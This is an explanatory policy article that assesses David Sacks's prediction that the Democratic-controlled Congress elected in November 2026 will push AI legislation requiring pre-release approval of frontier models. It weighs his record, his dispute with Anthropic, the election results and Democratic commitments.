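# David Sacks's prediction that a Democratic Congress will push major AI legislation

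## What did David Sacks predict?

On 7 November 2026, four days after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, the technology investor David Sacks said on the podcast All-In that it was "100%" that they would make a major push for legislation on artificial intelligence (AI). He expected them to want a federal department that must approve the most capable AI models before anyone can release them. He said the result would be a surveillance and censorship state.

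Sacks spent the first year of President Trump's second term as the White House's "AI czar", its lead adviser on AI policy. He now co-chairs the president's science council and still has direct access to Trump (Basu, 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*).

All-In is a talk show on business, technology and society hosted by Sacks, David Friedberg, Chamath Palihapitiya and Jason Calacanis. All but Calacanis have ties to the administration. Friedberg sits on the same science council as Sacks, and in September Palihapitiya was mentioned as a candidate for a new White House post on AI. Calacanis, who moderates, often criticises Trump over Iran and inflation, but he shares his co-hosts' view that AI is revolutionary.

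AI regulation came up repeatedly on the show well before the election. In August the hosts discussed regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In September Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, issued safety warnings that caused a stir in Washington, and Basu notes that the hosts devoted much of their next episode to portraying the reaction as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Sacks also had a stake in the midterms, having given his blessing to a campaign operation of more than $100 million, built to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favoured tougher rules. Democrats then "posted sweeping wins up and down the ballot", as Hendrix (2026) writes in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*.

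### The exchange on the podcast

Before Sacks gave his prediction, Friedberg described a future in which only the government is allowed to use AI tools. Calacanis asked for odds, and Sacks said he did not expect it to go that far.

He instead gave his own prediction, that there would be a federal department of AI and a mandatory review of the most capable models. Regulators would send back notes that the developer would have to address before release. Sacks expected concerns about disinformation to come up at this stage, like those of the COVID years, when federal officials pressed social media companies over posts about the virus and the vaccines.

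Sacks worried that officials would have a say in how AI models answer before the public gets them. It was his co-host Friedberg who worried about a government monopoly on AI, which would leave the public without access.

The financial blog ZeroHedge published the remarks in writing. Elsewhere the episode was received badly, for reasons that had little to do with AI and don't bear on whether Sacks is right about AI law. In *Silicon Valley Podcast Hosts Try to Understand Why Regular People Are Mad*, Koebler (2026) mocked the hosts for failing to see that the "oligarchs" who anger voters are people like themselves. Sacks had said that the economy was "quite good" and that voters were reacting to a perception. Koebler disputed this with survey data showing that more than half of Americans cannot afford an emergency fund. Sacks also said, "We lost a huge part of our base," which helps put his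 forecast in context, because he was predicting what the winning side would do only a few days after his own side had lost.

### Reporting, testing and approval

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. One example is Anthropic's Mythos, which worried the White House enough in May 2026 that officials considered overseeing such models before release. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so bills usually define frontier models by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), the developer's size, or both. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses both. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't cover companies that only build products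 on someone else's model.

The law's requirements for a frontier developer can vary widely. A reporting rule requires the developer to disclose information such as its safety plan, test results, or any serious incident, but leaves it free to choose its release date. California's act mostly consists of reporting rules.

In pre-release testing, a government body or outside experts test a model before the public can use it. The consequences of a bad result depend on the rule. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's testing body, access to major new models before release. The institute could send the companies its findings and suggest improvements, but it had no power to stop a launch.

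Pre-release approval, or licensing, makes release illegal until a government body permits it. American drug law works this way. A company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and when the agency turns down an application, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. Sacks's road map, with its notes that a developer must address, looks a lot like this process.

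The categories overlap somewhat. A test with a long waiting period delays a release about as effectively as a licence requirement, at least for a while. When the White House considered a 90-day review of frontier models this year, Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was a very long time in frontier AI and that the delay could slow American companies while China raced ahead. Basu reports that Trump weakened the plan. A developer might also hold back a model after a bad government test, even with no legal duty to do so, because its lawyers foresee a lawsuit. The bills can still be sorted by whether an official can lawfully refuse a release on the day the developer wants it.

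Some of the ideas discussed since the election would not give officials that power. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), the technology governance expert Nuala O'Connor sees support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly "required independent testing and transparency reporting". Such a law could be strict and expensive to comply with and still not be what Sacks described.

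Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can write a federal AI law as a floor, which lets California impose stricter requirements, or as a ceiling, which overrides any California requirements beyond it. This choice matters as much as the federal rule itself, because a modest federal reporting duty that displaced stricter state laws could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now. "Major AI legislation" therefore need not mean more regulation on balance, although Sacks plainly meant that it would.

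The other term, superintelligence, ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, uses a slightly lower threshold, AI that is "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. For example, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's AI safety body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Newsweek, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, wants Congress to ban superintelligence. In the ordinary sense, this would ban a kind of system that does not exist yet. Reading the proposal in the administration's sense would wrongly extend the ban to all AI, including spam filters.

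### Four claims in one forecast

Sacks's forecast runs together several claims that could come apart:

1. Democrats will push a major AI bill.
2. The bill will require pre-release approval of frontier models.
3. Officials will use the approval power to police speech.
4. The end state will be one of surveillance and censorship.

Sacks's "100%" applies only to the push, which is also the easiest of the four claims to get right, provided "major push" has a definite meaning. Members of Congress introduce more than ten thousand bills in a typical two-year term and most of them never advance, so a Democratic AI bill alone would prove little. A reasonable standard is that party leaders spend scarce time on it, with hearings, a committee vote and a place on the floor schedule. Democrats will hold the committee chairs when the next Congress convenes in January 2027, and they can do much of this without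 Republican help. Sacks was not alone in expecting this. On the day the episode came out, Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, reported that the incoming Democrats were already working on many tech regulations.

Anyone can read the bill to check whether it contains the approval requirement. Sacks's prediction of a new department has to be checked separately. Congress last created a cabinet department in 2002, for homeland security. It could give an existing agency the power to approve AI models, or it could create a department of AI that only collects reports. If Democrats propose a new AI agency, Sacks will have been right about that but possibly wrong about its powers.

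The list omits a step between the approval requirement and the policing of speech, which is that the bill has to become law. Regulators cannot send notes under a bill that fails in the Senate or is vetoed, and Sacks gave no probability that it would be enacted.

That omission matters because the last step in a chain can be unlikely even when the first is certain. Suppose someone is certain the push will happen and gives 70% to each of the four remaining steps, assuming the earlier ones have happened: the bill requires approval, it becomes law, officials use it to police speech, and a surveillance and censorship state follows. The chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The 70% is invented, and a Sacks sympathiser could raise it. But even on friendly assumptions, a listener who thought Sacks had put 100% on the whole story would be far off.

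Whether reviewers could police speech depends on what their notes to developers may cover. A reviewer might write that a model walks users through making a nerve agent, or that it repeats a false claim about vaccines. The procedure is the same in both cases, but the statute may not let the reviewer raise both subjects. Many frontier AI bills aim at catastrophic risk, meaning severe harms such as help with mass-casualty weapons or the loss of control of an AI system. Each bill has its own definition, but it would normally cover the nerve agent and not the vaccine claim. Sacks's scenario needs either a broader list of subjects or developers who give way on subjects that are not on the list. The second is plausible, because a company with a finished model and a competitor about to release its own has a strong reason to make a small change that an official asks for, whether or not the statute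 lets the official ask.

To monitor what people ask an AI system, the government would need a rule beyond pre-release review, such as a requirement that developers keep records of conversations or verify who their customers are. The review examines the model itself, before it has any public users. Congress could pass a monitoring rule without creating an approval system, and officials could also pressure AI companies about speech without one. The results Sacks fears could therefore come about even if he is wrong about the bill, and the bill could pass without leading to any of them.

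## What is Sacks's record on AI regulation?

By the time of the podcast, Sacks had worked on federal AI policy for almost two years. He had helped write the Trump administration's proposal for an AI law, and he expected the Democrats to push for nearly the opposite.

### His time in government

Trump named Sacks his AI and crypto czar on 5 December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). The post was new and came with no agency and no legal power to make rules, but Sacks could have considerable influence by drafting policies and persuading Trump to adopt them.

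Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary position limited to 130 days of work in any 12 months (DL News, *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*). He did not serve his days consecutively (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*), so he stayed until March 2026. On 26 March he said in a television interview that he had reached the end of his time, and Reuters reported that he would join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

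Sacks chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. It can only make recommendations, though Sacks pointed out that he could now make them on technology in general as well as AI. His influence came more from his access to Trump than from the title. He helped weaken the 90-day review of frontier models after he had left the White House staff, and in September CBS News still called him a top Trump adviser on AI in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

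This career gave Sacks a much closer view of what the White House and Republicans in Congress would accept than of what Democrats planned.

### The policies he helped make

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the names of Sacks, Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. It contained about 90 recommendations, most of them meant to speed up AI development and the building of data centres. The plan called for agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal AI money. It called for the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risk. It also called for the department's AI centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but gave the centre no power to block a release.

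In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to the order, AI dominance would require companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. It also directed Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

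Sacks defended the order the next day. In Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025), he complained of "50 different states running in 50 different directions", which he thought would be hardest on start-ups. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Sacks needed Congress to set a single national standard.

The White House sent Congress its national framework in March 2026. It was a short list of recommendations for a law, including protections for children and a broad preemption of state rules on AI development. Two of the recommendations bear directly on what Sacks said in November. The framework recommended that Congress not create a new federal body to make rules for AI, because existing agencies could handle the subject in their own fields, and that it stop federal officials from pressuring AI companies to change or suppress content for partisan reasons.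 A Democratic department of AI that sent developers notes about disinformation would go against both recommendations.

### The bipartisan bill he expected

Six days after the framework came out, Sacks said Congress could pass a bipartisan AI bill within months. "We've gotten a very good reception from Capitol Hill," he said in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). He added that he was happy to work with Democrats and thought many of them would also like a single national framework.

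There was reason for doubt even then, because senators of both parties had already rejected preemption. In July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By election day, more than seven months after the interview, Congress had not passed a national framework. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking Congress for federal rules.

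Bloomberg reported Sacks as saying that Congress "could" pass a bill, which is weaker than saying that it would. He was also promoting the bill at the time, so he had reason to sound optimistic. Still, he misjudged either how much Democrats wanted his framework or how quickly Congress could act on it. One miss is little evidence about his forecasting in general, but it is a reason not to take his "100%" at face value, since both forecasts depend on his reading of congressional Democrats. His November forecast is easier to fulfil, though, because a party can push for a bill without passing it.

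### From "Orwellian AI" to a federal department

Sacks was warning about censorship before the election campaign. In the autumn of 2025, he argued on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that people in power would use AI to control what the public reads. He also thought an assistant that knows everything about its user would be an ideal tool for government surveillance. He considered this a greater danger than machines turning on their makers.

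At that time he had state laws in mind, above all Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination", which covers AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* summarises the Republican argument that a developer who is liable when its system treats groups differently will adjust the system until the difference disappears, even if the original answer was accurate. On this view, a discrimination law can distort what a model tells people without mentioning speech.

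The site's summary of the Democratic case includes the reply that Sacks himself wanted the government to require "ideologically neutral" models. That reply has some merit. On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and neutrality. A condition on government purchases is much milder than a ban on releasing models, since a company can refuse it and still sell to everyone else. But the government still has to judge whether a model's answers are neutral.

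In June 2026, Sacks criticized Senator Sanders's proposal that the federal government take equity stakes in the top AI companies. He called it a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. Trump had hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes, so Sacks was disagreeing with his own president as well as with the left. Democrats were therefore not the only ones who might increase government control over AI.

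At about the same time, Sacks compared AI to climate change, as another "imminent catastrophe" that people used to justify government intervention on very little evidence. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* also reports that he described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" and conceded that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns. He said he was open to evidence of a real problem but objected to acting in a panic.

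Over the summer, Sacks predicted that an approval system for AI would begin as a self-regulatory organisation with voluntary standards and tests before release, and would later become mandatory. He called this a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The comparison suits his argument because FINRA's predecessor began in 1939 as an association that brokers could choose to join, and Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all of them in 1983.

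The department of AI that Sacks predicted in November is the end point of this story, and the prediction brings back the 2025 worry about censorship. The culprit is different, though, since his main target for most of 2026 was Anthropic.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

As early as October 2025, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Amodei rejected the charge. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a prominent Democratic donor, also defended Anthropic (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

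The capture argument rests on fixed costs. Suppose that complying with an AI law requires lawyers and testers who cost $20 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in August 2026, so it would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. The large company may dislike the law and still benefit from it, because the law removes its competitors.

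Amodei answers that the rules Anthropic supports mostly spare the challengers. In an August post, which Kahn (2026) covers in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Amodei noted that many of them exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending. Others apply only to the most advanced models. The start-up in the example would then pay nothing. This is a good answer for small companies, but it depends on where a bill sets its thresholds.

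In October, when a draft bill written by Anthropic was going around Capitol Hill, Sacks argued in a post that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The draft defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. By common estimates, OpenAI passed that level with GPT-4, released in 2023, and more companies will pass it as computing gets cheaper. A minimum revenue threshold like California's would meet much of Sacks's objection. He also wrote of the draft that "some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," according to the text of the post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This shows that he could imagine tolerating a frontier AI law.

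Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes catastrophic risk from AI very seriously, also attacked the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs confirming that the company had given the text to a small number of congressional offices.

Open models are a harder case for Anthropic's defenders. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and modify them. The developer can't recall them or monitor their use, so a law requiring either would effectively ban open release for developers of any size. In July Sacks objected to a different threat to open models, the labelling of Chinese ones as stolen technology. According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he cited two American start-ups, Cursor and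 Thinking Machines, that had built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. He argued that if American companies became afraid to use such models, they would depend on the few firms that sell access to closed ones, including Anthropic. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks.

Sacks also objects to the approval requirement itself. He argues that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Models would wait in line for testing while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. His underlying disagreement with Amodei is about power. In a post that Kahn quotes, Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, while his own side considers it "too powerful to centralize". If AI does become that powerful, whoever decides which models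 may exist will hold enormous power, and it would be naive to count on every future official to use it well.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000. Large chains may find it easier to comply, but the public is better off with food safety rules. The example counts against the claim that regulation always kills competition, but it applies less well to requiring approval for each AI model, because a restaurant does not need a permit for every new dish.

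Kahn pointed out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. China also makes companies pass a security assessment, which covers political content, before they offer many chatbots to the public. These rules weaken Sacks's claim that China will race ahead without constraints. The assessment gives some support to his other claim, that a government that controls the release of models may use that power to control their output, although China's censorship system long predates chatbots.

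### Slowing down without permission

In September Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most capable models. They wanted a government approval process and relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In a post, Sacks told them to slow down if they wanted to, since they were the frontier. He told them to stop pretending they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

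Sacks preferred product liability law, which lets people sue a company whose defective product harms them. The threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to test its product without an official telling it to. Sacks did not want an approval process to displace these lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device before sale barred many state lawsuits over its safety. An AI company might welcome an approval process because it could offer similar protection from lawsuits.

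But liability applies only after the harm is done, and a company can't always pay for the harm. It could pay claims for a few injuries, but not for a pandemic that its model helped someone start, and it would go bankrupt whether the damage was ten times its assets or a thousand times. Liability therefore gives companies too little incentive to prevent the catastrophic risks that frontier AI bills target. The suggestion that each company slow down by itself has a similar weakness, since a company that does so may lose its place to a rival. Europe uses both liability and regulation. Its strict product liability rules cover standalone software from 9 December 2026, as Constantin notes, and its AI Act separately imposes duties on the developers of the largest models.

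In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 30 November he published an essay setting out five kinds of safety regulation. It got a cool reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

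Anthropic, a leading AI company, had for months been proposing that the government have the power to stop a model, and had put draft legislation in front of Congress, so Sacks did not invent the idea. This makes his description of the Democrats' bill plausible, but it is not evidence that Democrats have adopted Anthropic's ideas.

### His money and his politics

Sacks made his career in the industry whose regulation he opposes. He was an early executive at PayPal and later co-founded Craft Ventures, a start-up investment firm. Federal law forbids government employees to work on matters that affect their own finances unless they sell the investments or receive a waiver. Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings after Trump chose him, as Weiss (2025) reports in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. The White House also gave him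 two ethics waivers, one for crypto and one for AI, because it judged his remaining holdings too small a share of his wealth to affect his work.

A New York Times investigation published in November 2025 found that Sacks still held 708 technology investments, directly or through funds, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI that his own policies might help. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said he had already refuted its accusations in detail. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

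Both sides can be right about the facts, because a waiver makes it lawful for an official to work on a subject in which he has a stake but doesn't remove the stake. The count of 449 holdings is a poor measure of the stake's size, since many software start-ups now describe themselves as AI companies and some of the holdings may be tiny. But an investor in hundreds of young technology companies would gain from light regulation, and these are the companies that Sacks says he wants to protect. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute, which is the basis of Sacks's argument about regulatory capture.

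His political stake is more direct, because he endorsed the midterm operation of more than $100 million and so had taken a side in the election before he interpreted its result. People in that position have a reason to describe the winners' plans in alarming terms, to rally allies and to make moderate Democrats wary of any bill.

Sacks's financial interests don't make his prediction false, and an investor has good reason to want an accurate view of what Congress will do. Those interests matter most where listeners have only his judgement to go on, as with the claim that reviewers will turn into censors, and least for the contents of a published bill, which listeners can check.

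## How certain is a Democratic push for AI legislation?

Sacks made his forecast while states were still counting votes, and the final results are even better for the Democrats than they looked that week. By 4 December they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, at least 87 more than the Republicans. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) reports that this is the largest majority for either party since the 1990 election. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026). In the Senate the Democrats will hold 56 of 100 seats, up from 47, according to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026). The 56 include two senators who sit with the party.

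A House bill needs 218 votes when every member votes, so Democratic leaders could lose 42 of their own members and still pass an AI bill without Republican votes. Recent majorities were much narrower, which let small groups "wield a lot of influence", as the political scientist Michele Swers told Lee. A few Democrats who dislike an AI bill will have much less leverage in January.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. But a Senate committee can approve a bill by simple majority, and the majority leader largely decides what reaches the floor.

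### Was it an AI election?

How hard the Democrats push will depend partly on what they think won them the election. The best evidence that AI mattered comes from local votes on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 contests on 3 November went against development. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

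The results are weaker evidence of national opinion than the score suggests. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), and a measure is most likely to reach the ballot in a town where residents have already organised against a project. Nine of the 40 results were on non-binding questions. None of the measures dealt with AI models, so a vote against a data centre is weak evidence of whether the voter wants the federal government to test frontier models.

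Still, hostility to data centres extends well beyond those towns. In exit polls, big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres won in 2026. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews won a Senate seat from the Republican Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped Democrats win.

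It is hard to know how much campaigning on data centres helped Democrats, because they also won where data centres were not the main issue. Mary Peltola, for example, won Alaska's Senate seat with a campaign about the cost of living. When a party gains ground nearly everywhere, any message its candidates used will seem to have worked.

The argument that this was not "the AI election" is based on what voters said influenced their votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote", as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. In the national exit poll, 39% of voters named the economy as the most important issue and 33% named the state of democracy, which leaves 28% for everything else. Nazworth (2026) gives these figures in *Did Voters Care About Democracy?*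 and cautions that early exit polls tend to be less accurate than later ones.

Cygnal works for Republicans, who have a reason to play down an issue that hurt them, but 1% is low enough that a moderate bias would hardly matter. The poll's categories are a bigger problem, because someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill would probably tell a pollster that the cost of living drove their vote. The 39% for the economy therefore likely includes some anger at AI, though nobody can say how much.

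In the same research, Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, which American voters have disliked for decades. In a Reuters poll published in October, most voters wanted the government to write new regulations for AI and thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough. Reuters's post-election summary of that result left out the percentages and the wording of the questions, so it is better evidence of the direction of opinion than of its strength.

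These findings are compatible because people can want a rule without choosing a candidate based on it. AI regulation is popular and carries few obvious risks with voters, so Democratic leaders are likely to push for it. But the polling shows little pressure to put it ahead of prices, so even a popular bill could wait a long time for a vote.

### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and their investors had tried to deter politicians from regulating AI, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

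The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and the preemption of state AI laws, and its largest donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Their biggest fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York State's AI safety law. Public First, the safety network, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat would still go to someone who wanted AI safety rules.

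In the general election, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham in South Carolina, the industry's largest expenditure on a competitive race, and lost that race as well. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That gives its own side too much credit, because Republicans in close races struggled regardless of who paid for the advertisements, and most of those whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

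The losses matter mainly because they weaken the threat of future spending. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $250 million from crypto and AI super PACs, most of it from crypto. White argues that the crypto committees get much of their influence in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them. Fairshake, their main committee, won all 74 races its candidates were likely to win anyway, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The industry also spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate, and he is now going back. AI's committees relied on a similar threat, and a Democrat deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill has less reason to fear it than a year ago. But the threat remains, because Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and its donors can easily afford more.

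### What Democrats had already promised

On 6 November, the day before the podcast came out, Reuters reported that Democrats were planning many bills on AI and data centres. Most of the commitments below come from that story, which AsiaOne published as *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Pallone's comes from Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, and Markey's from Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton.

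| Democrat | Commitment | When | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck Schumer, Senate leader | Protect consumers from higher energy costs linked to data centres | 5 November | Legislative priority, no bill named |
| Lori Trahan, Massachusetts representative | Independent evaluation of leading models; liability when AI systems act in harmful ways | 6 November, through an aide | Legislation |
| Zoe Lofgren, seeking the chair of the House Science Committee | "Responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation" | By 6 November | Legislation, no bill named |
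| Frank Pallone, in line to chair House Energy and Commerce | A "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech" | By 4 November | Unspecified |
| Abdul El-Sayed, senator-elect from Michigan | An independent agency with power to police AI developers | During the campaign | Legislation |
| Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus | AI executives to testify under oath | Election week | Oversight |
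| Ed Markey, Massachusetts senator | Large numbers of subpoenas | By 5 November | Oversight |

House Democrats had also been preparing as a group. In December 2025 their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a commission on AI and named Ted Lieu of California a co-chair. Lieu had earlier co-led a House AI task force with a Republican. The commission let the party work on its AI position almost a year before it won the power to act on it.

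The promises in the table differ a lot in how firm they are. Trahan's is the most specific, since it names two subjects for legislation and a staff member was willing to describe them. Markey's was a joke that Democrats would need new forests to supply the paper for all the subpoenas they were going to issue. Schumer has the most power on the list, but his priority was electricity bills, which is fairly different from the legislation Sacks had in mind.

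Oversight is easier than passing laws. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Neither requires 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to detail their security practices and to report cases in which their AI tools took actions the designers had not intended. The companies could ignore such a letter from the minority party, but they will find it harder to ignore the same members once they chair committees. Bracy cites a Politico report that several major Washington law firms are already hiring lawyers to help clients with congressional scrutiny.

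Sacks predicted legislation, however, and hearings don't always lead to it. They can help by producing evidence and publicly linking the committee's chair to a cause, but they can also become a substitute for passing a law. A committee that spends a year questioning chief executives on television gets much of the political benefit of acting on AI without settling any of the arguments about what a law should require.

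Democrats have kept their congressional leaders since the podcast. House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker on 18 November, and the full House votes on 3 January (Solender, 2026, *House Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker*). He won the nomination 251 to 11, and his letter to colleagues the day after the election promised to pursue affordability (Inquisitr, 2026, *House Democrats pick Hakeem Jeffries as speaker nominee in 251-11 vote*). On 1 December Senate Democrats chose Schumer as majority leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, whom progressive groups had backed. *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (MPR News, 2026) reports that the two men align on most issues, so the result probably changes little about which AI bills senators write. But El-Sayed and Bernie Sanders, who want some of the strongest restrictions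 on AI in the party, both backed Van Hollen.

Manny Rutinel's election to the House gives Sacks some further reason to worry. Rutinel, who won a Republican-held seat in Colorado, was one of the main authors of that state's AI law, which Sacks attacked in 2025 as a route to "Orwellian" AI. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, a privacy expert whom Bracy quotes, would not be surprised to see Rutinel join the Energy and Commerce Committee.

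### What could shrink or delay the push

The election gave Democrats a clear signal about data centres and a much weaker one about frontier models. The party could respond with bills on electricity prices and data centre siting, call these its AI agenda, and not regulate the models. Schumer's and Jeffries's stated priorities fit that course fairly well. Newton warns that restrictions on data centres would mostly "buy time", because AI companies can build in other states or countries. He also points out that the people who want action barely talk to each other: more than 800 local groups fighting data centres, parents of children harmed by chatbots, and the committees that fund AI safety candidates. All of them would welcome legislation, but they probably want different laws.

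Democrats also disagree about how far to go. Sanders and Casar want to curb the development of superintelligence and put a moratorium on new data centres. Scott Peters, a moderate from California, called the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". The party's new senators come from states as different as Maine, Kansas and Texas, and Franzen (2026) concludes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that there is no single Democratic mandate on AI. With 42 votes to spare in the House, these disagreements are more likely to narrow a bill than to defeat it. They could also delay it, since leaders rarely want a public fight within their party over a bill they expect the president to veto.

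Some critics on the left doubt that Schumer wants to fight the industry. In *Will Democrats bail out the billionaires?*, Duran (2026) points to Schumer's relatives and former staffers who work at OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic. Duran is openly hostile to Silicon Valley, and a relative's job is weak evidence of how a senator will run the Senate floor. Those companies also want different things from Congress, and Anthropic is lobbying for regulation. Schumer has since announced that he will retire in 2028, which Duran thinks makes the connections matter more. Retiring could just as easily free him from worrying about donors. Wilkins more mildly questions whether Democratic leaders in general have the nerve to confront such a wealthy industry.

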